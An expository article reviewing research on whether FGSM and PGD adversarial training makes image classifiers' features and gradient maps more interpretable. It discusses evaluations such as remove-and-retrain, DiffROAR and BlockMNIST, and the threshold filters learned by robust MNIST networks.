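# Whether adversarial training makes image classifiers' features easier to interpret: evidence from FGSM and PGD

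## What FGSM and PGD training do, and what counts as an interpretable feature

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. A change to the image too faint for a person to notice can make the network choose the wrong class with high confidence. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which generates new adversarial examples against the network as it learns and trains it to classify those correctly too.

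The idea that adversarial training also makes networks easier to interpret is almost as old as the method. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produces an adversarial example in a single step, and used it to train a network on handwritten digits. In the one figure offered as evidence, the learned weights looked "significantly more localized and interpretable" than those of a network trained the ordinary way. Six years later, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, still treated the human-like representations of robust networks as unconfirmed, while noting that a great deal of research already relied on them. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on the training method and on what "interpretable" means.

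### The training objective and the two attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss anywhere in a small neighbourhood of that image:

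$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution that such pairs come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss. The perturbation δ has one entry per pixel value, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations that the attack may use. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, 𝒮 contains every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, it contains every δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε.

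Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack. For each batch of images, the attack finds an approximate worst δ while the weights are held fixed. For the outer minimum, the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ, treating δ as a constant. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ is a true maximiser. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

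FGSM training and PGD training differ only in how they approximate the inner maximum. FGSM uses

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The sign function discards the size of each derivative and keeps its direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, up or down. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. Mądry and colleagues trained on the perturbed images alone.

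Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the ℓ∞ version as

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where t counts the steps, α is the step size and 𝒮(x) is the allowed region around the original image. The projection Π returns any point that has left this region: it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value, and to the range that a valid image can have. Under the ℓ2 norm the step follows the gradient divided by its own length, and the projection shrinks δ whenever it grows longer than ε.

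PGD training usually begins from a random start, a point drawn at random within the budget, and single-step training can do the same. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) adopts a recipe that draws a random δ, takes one gradient step from there and pulls the result back inside the budget. Taking one step instead of several saves training time. On two graphics processors, training a network on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours without attacks, 2.9 hours with one step and 9.1 hours with seven.

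### When one step is enough

Suppose the loss were exactly linear in the input, so that L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ, where g is the input gradient. The term g·δ is a sum of products gᵢδᵢ, one per pixel value, and an ℓ∞ budget of ε limits each δᵢ separately, so each product can be maximized on its own. The maximum is at δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where gᵢ is negative. This is the FGSM perturbation, and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. FGSM therefore solves the inner problem exactly for this loss and norm.

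The best step depends on the norm. An ℓ2 constraint limits the combined size of all the pixel changes, and the best step is along g itself, because a sign step would use as much of that limit on a pixel with a tiny gradient as on one with a large gradient.

The loss does not have to be strictly linear for FGSM to be exact. In logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, the loss is curved, but FGSM is still exact because the loss always rises as a single linear score moves towards the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

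A deep network has curvature in the way. To second order,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Doubling δ doubles the gradient term and quadruples the curvature term. So a single step is nearly exact for a small enough budget and gets less reliable as the budget grows.

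A one-dimensional slice shows how. Suppose the loss along some direction is L(δ) = 2 + 0.1δ − 0.01δ², with |δ| at most 8. The slope at δ = 0 is 0.1, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8. Extending that slope in a straight line would give a loss of 2.8 there, but the actual loss is 2.16 because the curve peaks at δ = 5. PGD with steps of 2 moves from 0 to 2 to 4, then alternates between 6 and 4, because the slope is slightly positive at 4 and slightly negative at 6. The loss at both points is 2.24, and the true maximum is 2.25.

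With the budget cut to 4, FGSM and PGD both end at δ = 4, the best allowed point, so the difference between them disappears. With the budget raised to 12, FGSM reaches a loss of 1.76, lower than the loss of 2 on the untouched image, so its perturbation makes the example easier to classify.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) similarly describes the iterated attack as a series of small linear steps along a nonlinear loss. PGD can still stop at a low local peak. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This doesn't rule out a much higher peak somewhere, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find one.

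A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface so that FGSM's single step fails to find a damaging perturbation. Mądry and colleagues saw the second outcome at large perturbation budgets, where their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. A sudden collapse in robustness to PGD during single-step training is called catastrophic overfitting. PGD training makes this outcome less likely because PGD's later steps adjust to the curvature. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the loss surface of an ordinary network as strongly curved in a few directions and that of an adversarially trained network as much flatter.

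### Datasets, budgets and current accuracy

Most of the experiments use five image datasets. Perturbation budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Usual ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28×28 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street, colour | 32×32 | Often 8/255 |
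| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles in 10 classes, colour | 32×32 | 8/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | 64×64 | Often 8/255 |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | Usually cropped to 224×224 | 4/255 |

People can still read MNIST digits attacked with a budget of 0.3, because nearly every pixel in the originals is either ink or blank paper. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attack allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, which makes it impossible to classify reliably. To a lesser degree, attacks may already remove the information needed to classify some CIFAR-10 images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which accuracy under attack levels off near 90% as networks and datasets grow, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too.

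ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets cannot be compared directly, because each can allow perturbations that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0 that are common for that dataset. But an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attack change a single pixel value by 0.5, which an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. Goodwin and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 for the larger photographs in Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with its classes merged into a few broad groups.

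"Stronger training" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean more steps, which bring the attack closer to the same inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, while Huang and colleagues used 10 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. It can also mean a larger budget, which changes the maximum itself and makes the task harder. For ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy (the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack) of 46.95% at 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. Finally, stronger training can mean a different norm.

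Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to test it. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD, all at the same budget. To make results comparable, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy against it. Single-step training gives respectable results at 8/255 when it doesn't collapse. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a single-step network from that leaderboard at 43.21% on CIFAR-10.

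The best RobustBench networks in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reach 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 62.12% on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. Their accuracies on clean images are 93.6% and 78.80%. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what the latest methods can do.

### What "interpretable" can mean

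Researchers call features "interpretable" based on at least five kinds of evidence, and a network can improve on one kind while staying the same on the others.

The weight plots of Goodfellow and colleagues are the oldest kind of evidence, pictures of what single units respond to. In a deep network, the usual picture is a feature visualisation. Goodwin and colleagues, for example, start from noise or a test image and use PGD to raise the activation of one unit in the last hidden layer. They judged the resulting pictures by eye, without a score or independent viewers. Even a clear picture shows only an image built to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and the unit may behave differently on ordinary photographs. It may also respond to several unrelated things, as can happen under superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

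Other experiments test which cue a network relies on. A typical test image has the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, and the experimenter counts how often the network's answer matches the outline. People mostly go by shape in such tests, so a strong shape bias counts as human-like. But shape bias concerns only one cue, and a network could depend on outlines through rules that nobody could understand. The usual score also leaves out images for which the network's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. More shape bias does not necessarily come with better recognition, either. Huang and colleagues cite a result in which training on noisy images raised shape bias but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images.

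Tests with human participants look like the most direct evidence, but what they show depends heavily on the task. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked 60 people to classify 1,008 images generated to make pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagree. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the images, matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants. The gap is real, but the images were unusually difficult by design, and agreement on a class doesn't show which features led the network to it. In other tests, where people predict a network's answer from an explanation, they may succeed simply because they recognise the object.

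Most claims about robust networks rest on input gradients, also called saliency maps when shown as images. If people recognise the object or class in the map, the gradient is perceptually aligned. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) automate a related test by reducing the image and its gradient to edge maps and measuring how well the two match. They compared 38 classifiers and vision-language models within groups that faced the same attack, and the score ranked about five in six pairs of models in the same order as robust accuracy. This is decent evidence that image-like gradients and robustness are correlated, but it is no evidence about what the networks use, because a filter that only traced the outlines of its input would also score very well.

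Such a filter is not faithful. A faithful map marks the pixels that the network's output depends on. Experimenters usually test for this by deleting or altering the marked pixels and measuring how much the output changes. Deletion is an imperfect test because a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training data. Gradients are also limited because they describe only the effect of tiny changes. At δ = 5 in the loss slice above, the gradient is zero, although a move of any size in either direction changes the loss.

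A faithful map can be unreadable. In the classifier for 3s and 7s, the weights fully describe how each pixel affects the score. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the signs of these weights, which give the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation, and remarked that a person would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

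## Clearer gradient maps, and whether they show what the network uses

The best-known evidence that PGD training makes networks interpretable is that people found the trained networks' gradient maps readable. Later experiments tested whether the pixels marked in those maps affected the classification.

### What the maps look like

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018) compared ordinary networks with PGD-trained ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST's digits and ResNets, a common deep architecture, for the photographs in the other two datasets. On each dataset they trained separate robust networks under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, all with a random start.

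Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the PGD-trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out. This happened even when the training perturbations were small. On Restricted ImageNet, the ℓ∞ limit was 0.005, so each pixel could change by little more than one of the 255 brightness steps. But they judged the maps only by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

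They also ran PGD on test images with perturbation budgets large enough to change the images visibly. These budgets were well above the ones used in training, except for MNIST under ℓ∞.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget in training | ℓ∞ budget for the pictures | ℓ2 budget in training | ℓ2 budget for the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
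| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

Attacks on the ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the original images, while attacks on the PGD-trained networks produced images with features of another class. Many of the latter could be mistaken for members of that class. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) show the same contrast in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, where they pushed a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird towards the class "ship" with increasing perturbation budgets. The bird gradually became recognisable as a ship when they attacked a PGD-trained network, but still looked like a bird with added noise when they attacked an ordinary one.

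These pictures provide evidence beyond the maps, because a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and PGD follows gradients a long way from the original photograph. The pictures also make it less likely that the networks withstand attacks only because their gradients point in useless directions.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the result by invariance. A robust network has to give the same answer under every small perturbation, and people ignore those perturbations too, so the network should end up closer to human vision. This seems right, but invariance only rules out some of the features that people can't see. The network could still combine the remaining features in ways that no person would. For this reason, Helland and VanHoudnos prefer the term "human-recognizability". "Interpretability" suggests that a network explains its decisions, and they doubt that a picture of gradients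 explains them.

The visual pattern also appears in face recognition. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, examined inversion gradients, which arise when someone tries to reconstruct a person's face from a trained classifier. These gradients were generally more recognisable in more robust classifiers, and in adversarially trained ones they showed the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The evidence is again visual, consisting of heatmaps for two people at two stages of the reconstruction. One exception was a classifier with sparse gradients that barely resembled a face, yet a modified attack still recovered most of the faces from it. Smith and colleagues conclude that heatmaps alone can't measure how vulnerable a classifier is to reconstruction.

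More robustness doesn't always bring clearer gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared the input gradients of CIFAR-10 networks with the direction in which each image becomes more probable under the distribution of real images. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. On 64×64 ImageNet photographs, excessively robust networks lost accuracy and gradient alignment. Presumably, a network that has to ignore very large perturbations also ignores parts of the object.

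### Measuring distance from natural images

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tried to measure what Tsipras and colleagues had judged by eye. They started from the idea that the images that could plausibly belong to a dataset fill only a thin surface, called the image manifold, within the space of all pixel arrangements, most of which look like static. An image still looks natural if an attack moves it along this surface, but looks noisy if the attack moves it off.

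Nobody can write down the manifold, so Kim and colleagues approximated it with a VAE-GAN, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them realistically. They trained one each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The encoder reduces an image to a short code, 10 numbers for the two greyscale datasets and 128 for CIFAR-10, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The distance of an image x from the manifold is then

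$$d(x) = \lVert x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)) \rVert_2$$

An image much like the training data changes little when it is encoded and decoded, so d is small. A short code can't store arbitrary noise, so the rebuilt version of a noisy image lacks most of the noise, and d is large.

Kim and colleagues measured d for adversarial examples with an ℓ2 budget of 12. Their pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this equals 6 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. They left out attacks that failed to change the network's prediction. On all three datasets, adversarial examples for PGD-trained networks were closer to the manifold than those for ordinary networks, and a larger training budget brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training straightens a decision boundary that ordinary training leaves tilted.

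The distance improves on judging by eye, but it depends on what the VAE-GAN can reproduce. Such networks tend to rebuild smooth changes more easily than fine detail, so a small d could partly reflect a smooth perturbation. The distance also measures only how natural the attacked images are. Kim and colleagues warn against reading more into visual quality, and give the example of guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that produces sharp maps. Earlier work had shown that it largely recovers parts of the input image, regardless of the network's output.

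### Removing pixels and retraining

Deleting the pixels that a map marks as important tests whether the map is faithful, but part of any drop in accuracy occurs because the network wasn't trained on damaged images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant, an ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on equally damaged images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original drop came from the lack of training on such images.

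Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed remove and retrain (ROAR). The experimenter ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their importance on the map, replaces the top fraction with a constant colour, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Keep and retrain (KAR) replaces the lowest-ranked pixels instead. With a good map, accuracy should fall a lot in ROAR and only a little in KAR. The plain gradients of ordinary networks did no better than the baseline, a random ranking of the pixels.

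Kim and colleagues applied both tests to CIFAR-10 networks trained with different budgets. For each map, they replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained three new networks at each fraction. The ROAR score is the area above the resulting accuracy curve, and the KAR score is the area below it, each minus the same area for a random ranking. A score of zero therefore means the map did no better than chance.

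Scores rose strongly with the training budget in every comparison except the KAR score for the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained networks. When Kim and colleagues multiplied each gradient value by the pixel value, the trend appeared there too. They suggest that ℓ2 training is better at bringing out the most important pixels, which ROAR removes, and ℓ∞ training is better at identifying the unimportant ones, which KAR removes.

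Kim and colleagues varied the budget, the norm and the loss that PGD maximised, but every attack took 40 steps. The results therefore can't show whether networks trained with one-step attacks would have worse maps than networks trained with many-step attacks. The ℓ2 budgets ran from 0 to 1.6 in increments of 0.08. The appendix gives the ℓ∞ range as 0 to 0.4 in increments of 0.002, but 0.4 is probably a misprint for 0.04, which would give 20 increments, as in the ℓ2 series.

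### The cost in clean accuracy

Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy on clean images fell almost steadily as the ROAR and KAR scores rose, with the same ℓ2 exception. Their network was small and only 73.6% accurate after ordinary training, but larger networks also lose accuracy when trained adversarially. Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 92.20% accurate after ordinary training, 86.54% after PGD training at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255.

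Tsipras and colleagues give a simple model in which this loss is unavoidable. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another d features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny, so each is almost pure noise.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the average. An attack that shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the average's mean to −0.03y, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. Such a small shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

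Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this data model, any classifier with a clean error rate of at most δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. Real images needn't follow the model, but the result suggests that clearer maps and lower accuracy could both come from the network giving up many weak patterns that help with classification and look like noise in a gradient map.

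### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind gradient maps more directly: pixels with large gradients should matter more than pixels with small ones. ROAR looks only at the top of the ranking. Their test, DiffROAR, compares the two ends:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = A_{\text{top}}(k) - A_{\text{bottom}}(k)$$

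A_top(k) is the test accuracy of a new network trained on images that keep only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients, with all other pixels set to zero. A_bottom(k) is the same for the k% with the smallest gradients. A random ranking gives a difference, A_top(k) − A_bottom(k), of zero on average. A negative difference means that the pixels with small gradients are more informative.

The robust networks were trained with eight-step PGD without a random start, at several ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The MLPs are fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and ImageNet-10 contains 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes.

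| Dataset and network | DiffROAR after ordinary training | DiffROAR after PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, MLP | Positive | Positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | Close to zero for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

Three other architectures gave similar results. At k = 20%, DiffROAR was roughly −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, and about 15 points for all three after ℓ∞ training at 6/255. Larger budgets raised the score on all four datasets, with the number of steps held fixed, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

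### What retraining can and cannot prove

A high score in any of these tests shows that the marked pixels carry information about the label. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) states that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information the altered images hold about the class. To conclude that the original network used the marked pixels, one must also assume that the retrained network learns the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues call this assumption the major limitation of their test.

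If a network recognises ships only by the water around them but its map marks the hull, the map would still get a high KAR score, because a new network trained on hulls alone would classify ships well. An accurate map could also score badly. If an ordinary network adds up faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, cutting the image into scattered pixels may destroy those patterns. Redundancy is another problem, because when several pixels carry the same information, removing some of them changes nothing until the last one is removed.

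The arrangement of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. A retrained network can still recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this leak can distort the scores badly. The leak raises the retrained network's accuracy, which makes a sharp map look worse in ROAR and better in KAR. This somewhat supports Kim and colleagues' ℓ∞ result, because both scores rose with the budget there, and the leak would push them in opposite directions.

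DiffROAR is harder to judge, because removing the top pixels may leak a different amount of information than removing the bottom ones. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros, but a network can probably still distinguish noise from the rest of the photograph. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a better fix from the 2022 work, which fills the gaps with a noisy linear estimate so that the network can't detect where they were.

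Retraining still seems better than not retraining. When Shah and colleagues skipped it, their results were inconsistent across architectures and datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) rates ROAR and KAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because they control for the unfamiliar look of damaged images.

### A dataset with a known answer

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image stacks two 28×28 blocks. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other holds a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in a random half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

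Ordinary and PGD-trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the patch changed almost none of their answers, so neither depended on it. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the patch, while those of the networks PGD-trained with ℓ2 perturbations highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues got the same result with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

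They propose that the gradients of ordinary networks suffer from feature leakage, in which a map for one image also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other images. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients then highlighted only the digit.

A smaller example shows how leakage can arise. Shah and colleagues trained networks on inputs with ten numbers, where one of the first five is +1 or −1, matching the label, and all the others are zero. A classifier that adds up the first five numbers would always be right, but its gradient would be equally large on all five, including the four that are zero. The ordinary networks in the experiment had gradients like this, and Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have them even when it separates the classes as widely as possible.

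An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 can shift a simple sum of the five numbers by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, more than enough to reverse the sign of a sum of 1. A classifier can resist this by first shrinking each number towards zero by 0.35, and setting it to zero if its magnitude was smaller than that. Changes to the four empty positions then have no effect, and the attack can reduce the useful number only from 1 to 0.65, which leaves 0.30 after shrinking. The answer stays correct, and the gradient on the original input is non-zero only at the useful number. Networks that Shah and colleagues trained at this budget also had gradients concentrated there.

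So the ordinary gradient correctly shows that drawing part of a digit over the patch could change the network's answer. But it is a mistake to read the map as showing which pixels produced the answer for this image. A sharp map can mislead in the same way, since a clear shape in the gradient may show what would change the answer rather than what the network relied on.

Shah and colleagues also tried five more elaborate methods, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image, and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time. All five highlighted the uninformative block in ordinary networks, and none did in the robust ones. This is good evidence that PGD training can make maps more faithful as well as clearer, at least when one object contains all the information about the class. In photographs, the background often contains some of that information too,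 and nobody knows in advance which pixels a network should be using.

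## Digits: what networks learn on MNIST and on colour house numbers

MNIST networks are small enough for a person to inspect most of the weights, so researchers don't have to rely on gradient maps. PGD training produced filters in these networks that are about as easy to understand as a filter can be. But an MNIST network with readable filters can still respond to digits in ways that make no sense to people.

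### Pixel thresholds in the first layer

Mądry and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with two networks that they had trained with PGD at ε = 0.3, starting from different random weights. The first layer of each network has 32 filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. The PGD-trained networks used only three of the 32, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter can't detect an edge or a curve, because it responds to one pixel at a time. Together with the ReLU that follows it, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it computes

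$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$$

where x is the brightness of the pixel and α and β are constants. If α is positive, the output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α and rises in a straight line above that threshold. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

MNIST stores blank paper as black (0) and ink as white (1). With ε = 0.3, an attack can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no lower than 0.7. A hard cut-off anywhere between these values removes both changes by setting each pixel to exactly 0 or 1. The filters in the PGD-trained networks are softer, and a single one, such as a filter with a threshold of 0.5 and α = 1, protects only the black pixels.

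| Pixel | Change under attack | Output of the ReLU filter | Output of a hard cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 → 0.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| White | 1 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 1 → 1 |

Two soft filters could together do what the hard cut-off does. If a later layer subtracts a copy with a threshold of 0.6 from a copy with a threshold of 0.4, the result is 0 for pixels up to 0.4 and 0.2 for pixels from 0.6 upwards, so changes within either range have no effect. Mądry and colleagues don't report whether their networks do this. They found that the second layer's weights were relatively sparse and had a much wider range of values than in the ordinary network.

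The output layer differed too. Both PGD-trained networks had very uneven class biases (the constants added to each class's score), in similar patterns. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack than others, so the networks became more cautious about predicting certain classes.

They call all these tricks intuitive. But when they built them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image. So the parts that a person can easily describe don't explain the robustness by themselves.

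The thresholds also depend on MNIST being almost purely black and white. In a colour photograph, pixel values are spread over the whole range, so many pixels lie close to any threshold and a small change can push them across it. A threshold would also remove shading that the network needs.

### Other norms and unrecognisable images

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues had published, probably one of the two they had inspected. For each test image, Schott's group ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation. They measured its size in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

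They compared this network with an ordinary one and with one that turned every pixel black or white, using a cut-off of 0.5, before classifying the image. They also tested their own method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which learns a separate model of how each digit looks and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image. In the table, the first number in each cell is the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, and the percentage is the accuracy at the stated budget.

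| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | ℓ2, budget 1.5 | ℓ0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.08, 0% | 1.1, 8% | 9 pixels, 19% |
| Hard cut-off | 98.5% | 0.34, 64% | 0.9, 3% | 11 pixels, 38% |
| PGD-trained (ℓ∞) | 98.8% | 0.34, 88% | 1.4, 35% | 4 pixels, 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23, 8% | 2.3, 80% | 22 pixels, 78% |

Schott and colleagues conclude that PGD training does little better than the cut-off. The medians under ℓ∞ are equal, but at the budget used in training, PGD training scores 88% and the cut-off 64%, which is a large difference. The cut-off probably fails on the grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes, since a change of 0.3 can push only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 across 0.5.

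The PGD-trained network's results are much worse for the other two norms. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 on all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, so the training attacks included perturbations far longer than 1.4, but they never changed any pixel by more than 0.3. Turning two black pixels white gives a length of only 1.41, and a threshold filter that blocks a change of 0.3 lets a change of 1 through. This could explain why altering four pixels was enough to change half of the network's answers, compared with nine pixels for the ordinary network.

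Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy on MNIST under ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5. They used PGD, which needs gradients. A threshold filter's output is flat for a black pixel, so the gradient is zero even when a larger change would affect the output. Schott and colleagues found the network's weakness to ℓ2 perturbations mainly with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's final answers. With ℓ2 perturbations limited to 1.5, that attack cut accuracy to 37%, while an iterated gradient attack left it at 88%.

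Schott and colleagues also examined the smallest ℓ2 perturbations that changed each model's prediction. Those for the PGD-trained network were clearly visible but made little sense as changes to a digit, while many of those for ABS produced an image somewhere between two digits. The researchers then adjusted random noise until a model gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. The ordinary and PGD-trained networks both became confident about images unrecognisable as digits, but ABS did not.

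Schott and colleagues made these comparisons by eye, without test participants. Their attacks on ABS may also have been weaker, because its structure prevents the usual computation of gradients, although they designed an attack for it. ABS doesn't seem to be a general replacement either, since a preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The results still show that high ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST doesn't require a network to recognise digits as people do.

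### Why the gradients can still look clear

Tsipras and colleagues' readable MNIST gradients are compatible with these results. A gradient describes how a network responds to tiny changes, while the perturbations that Schott and colleagues found often involve large changes to a few pixels.

The threshold filters may produce some of the gradient map's clarity. If all three filters have a positive α, the gradient is exactly zero on blank paper, because a tiny change there can't reach the threshold. Only pixels with ink can appear in the map, so it follows the digit to some extent whatever the later layers do. This would make the gradient look better without making the network's reasoning more like a human's.

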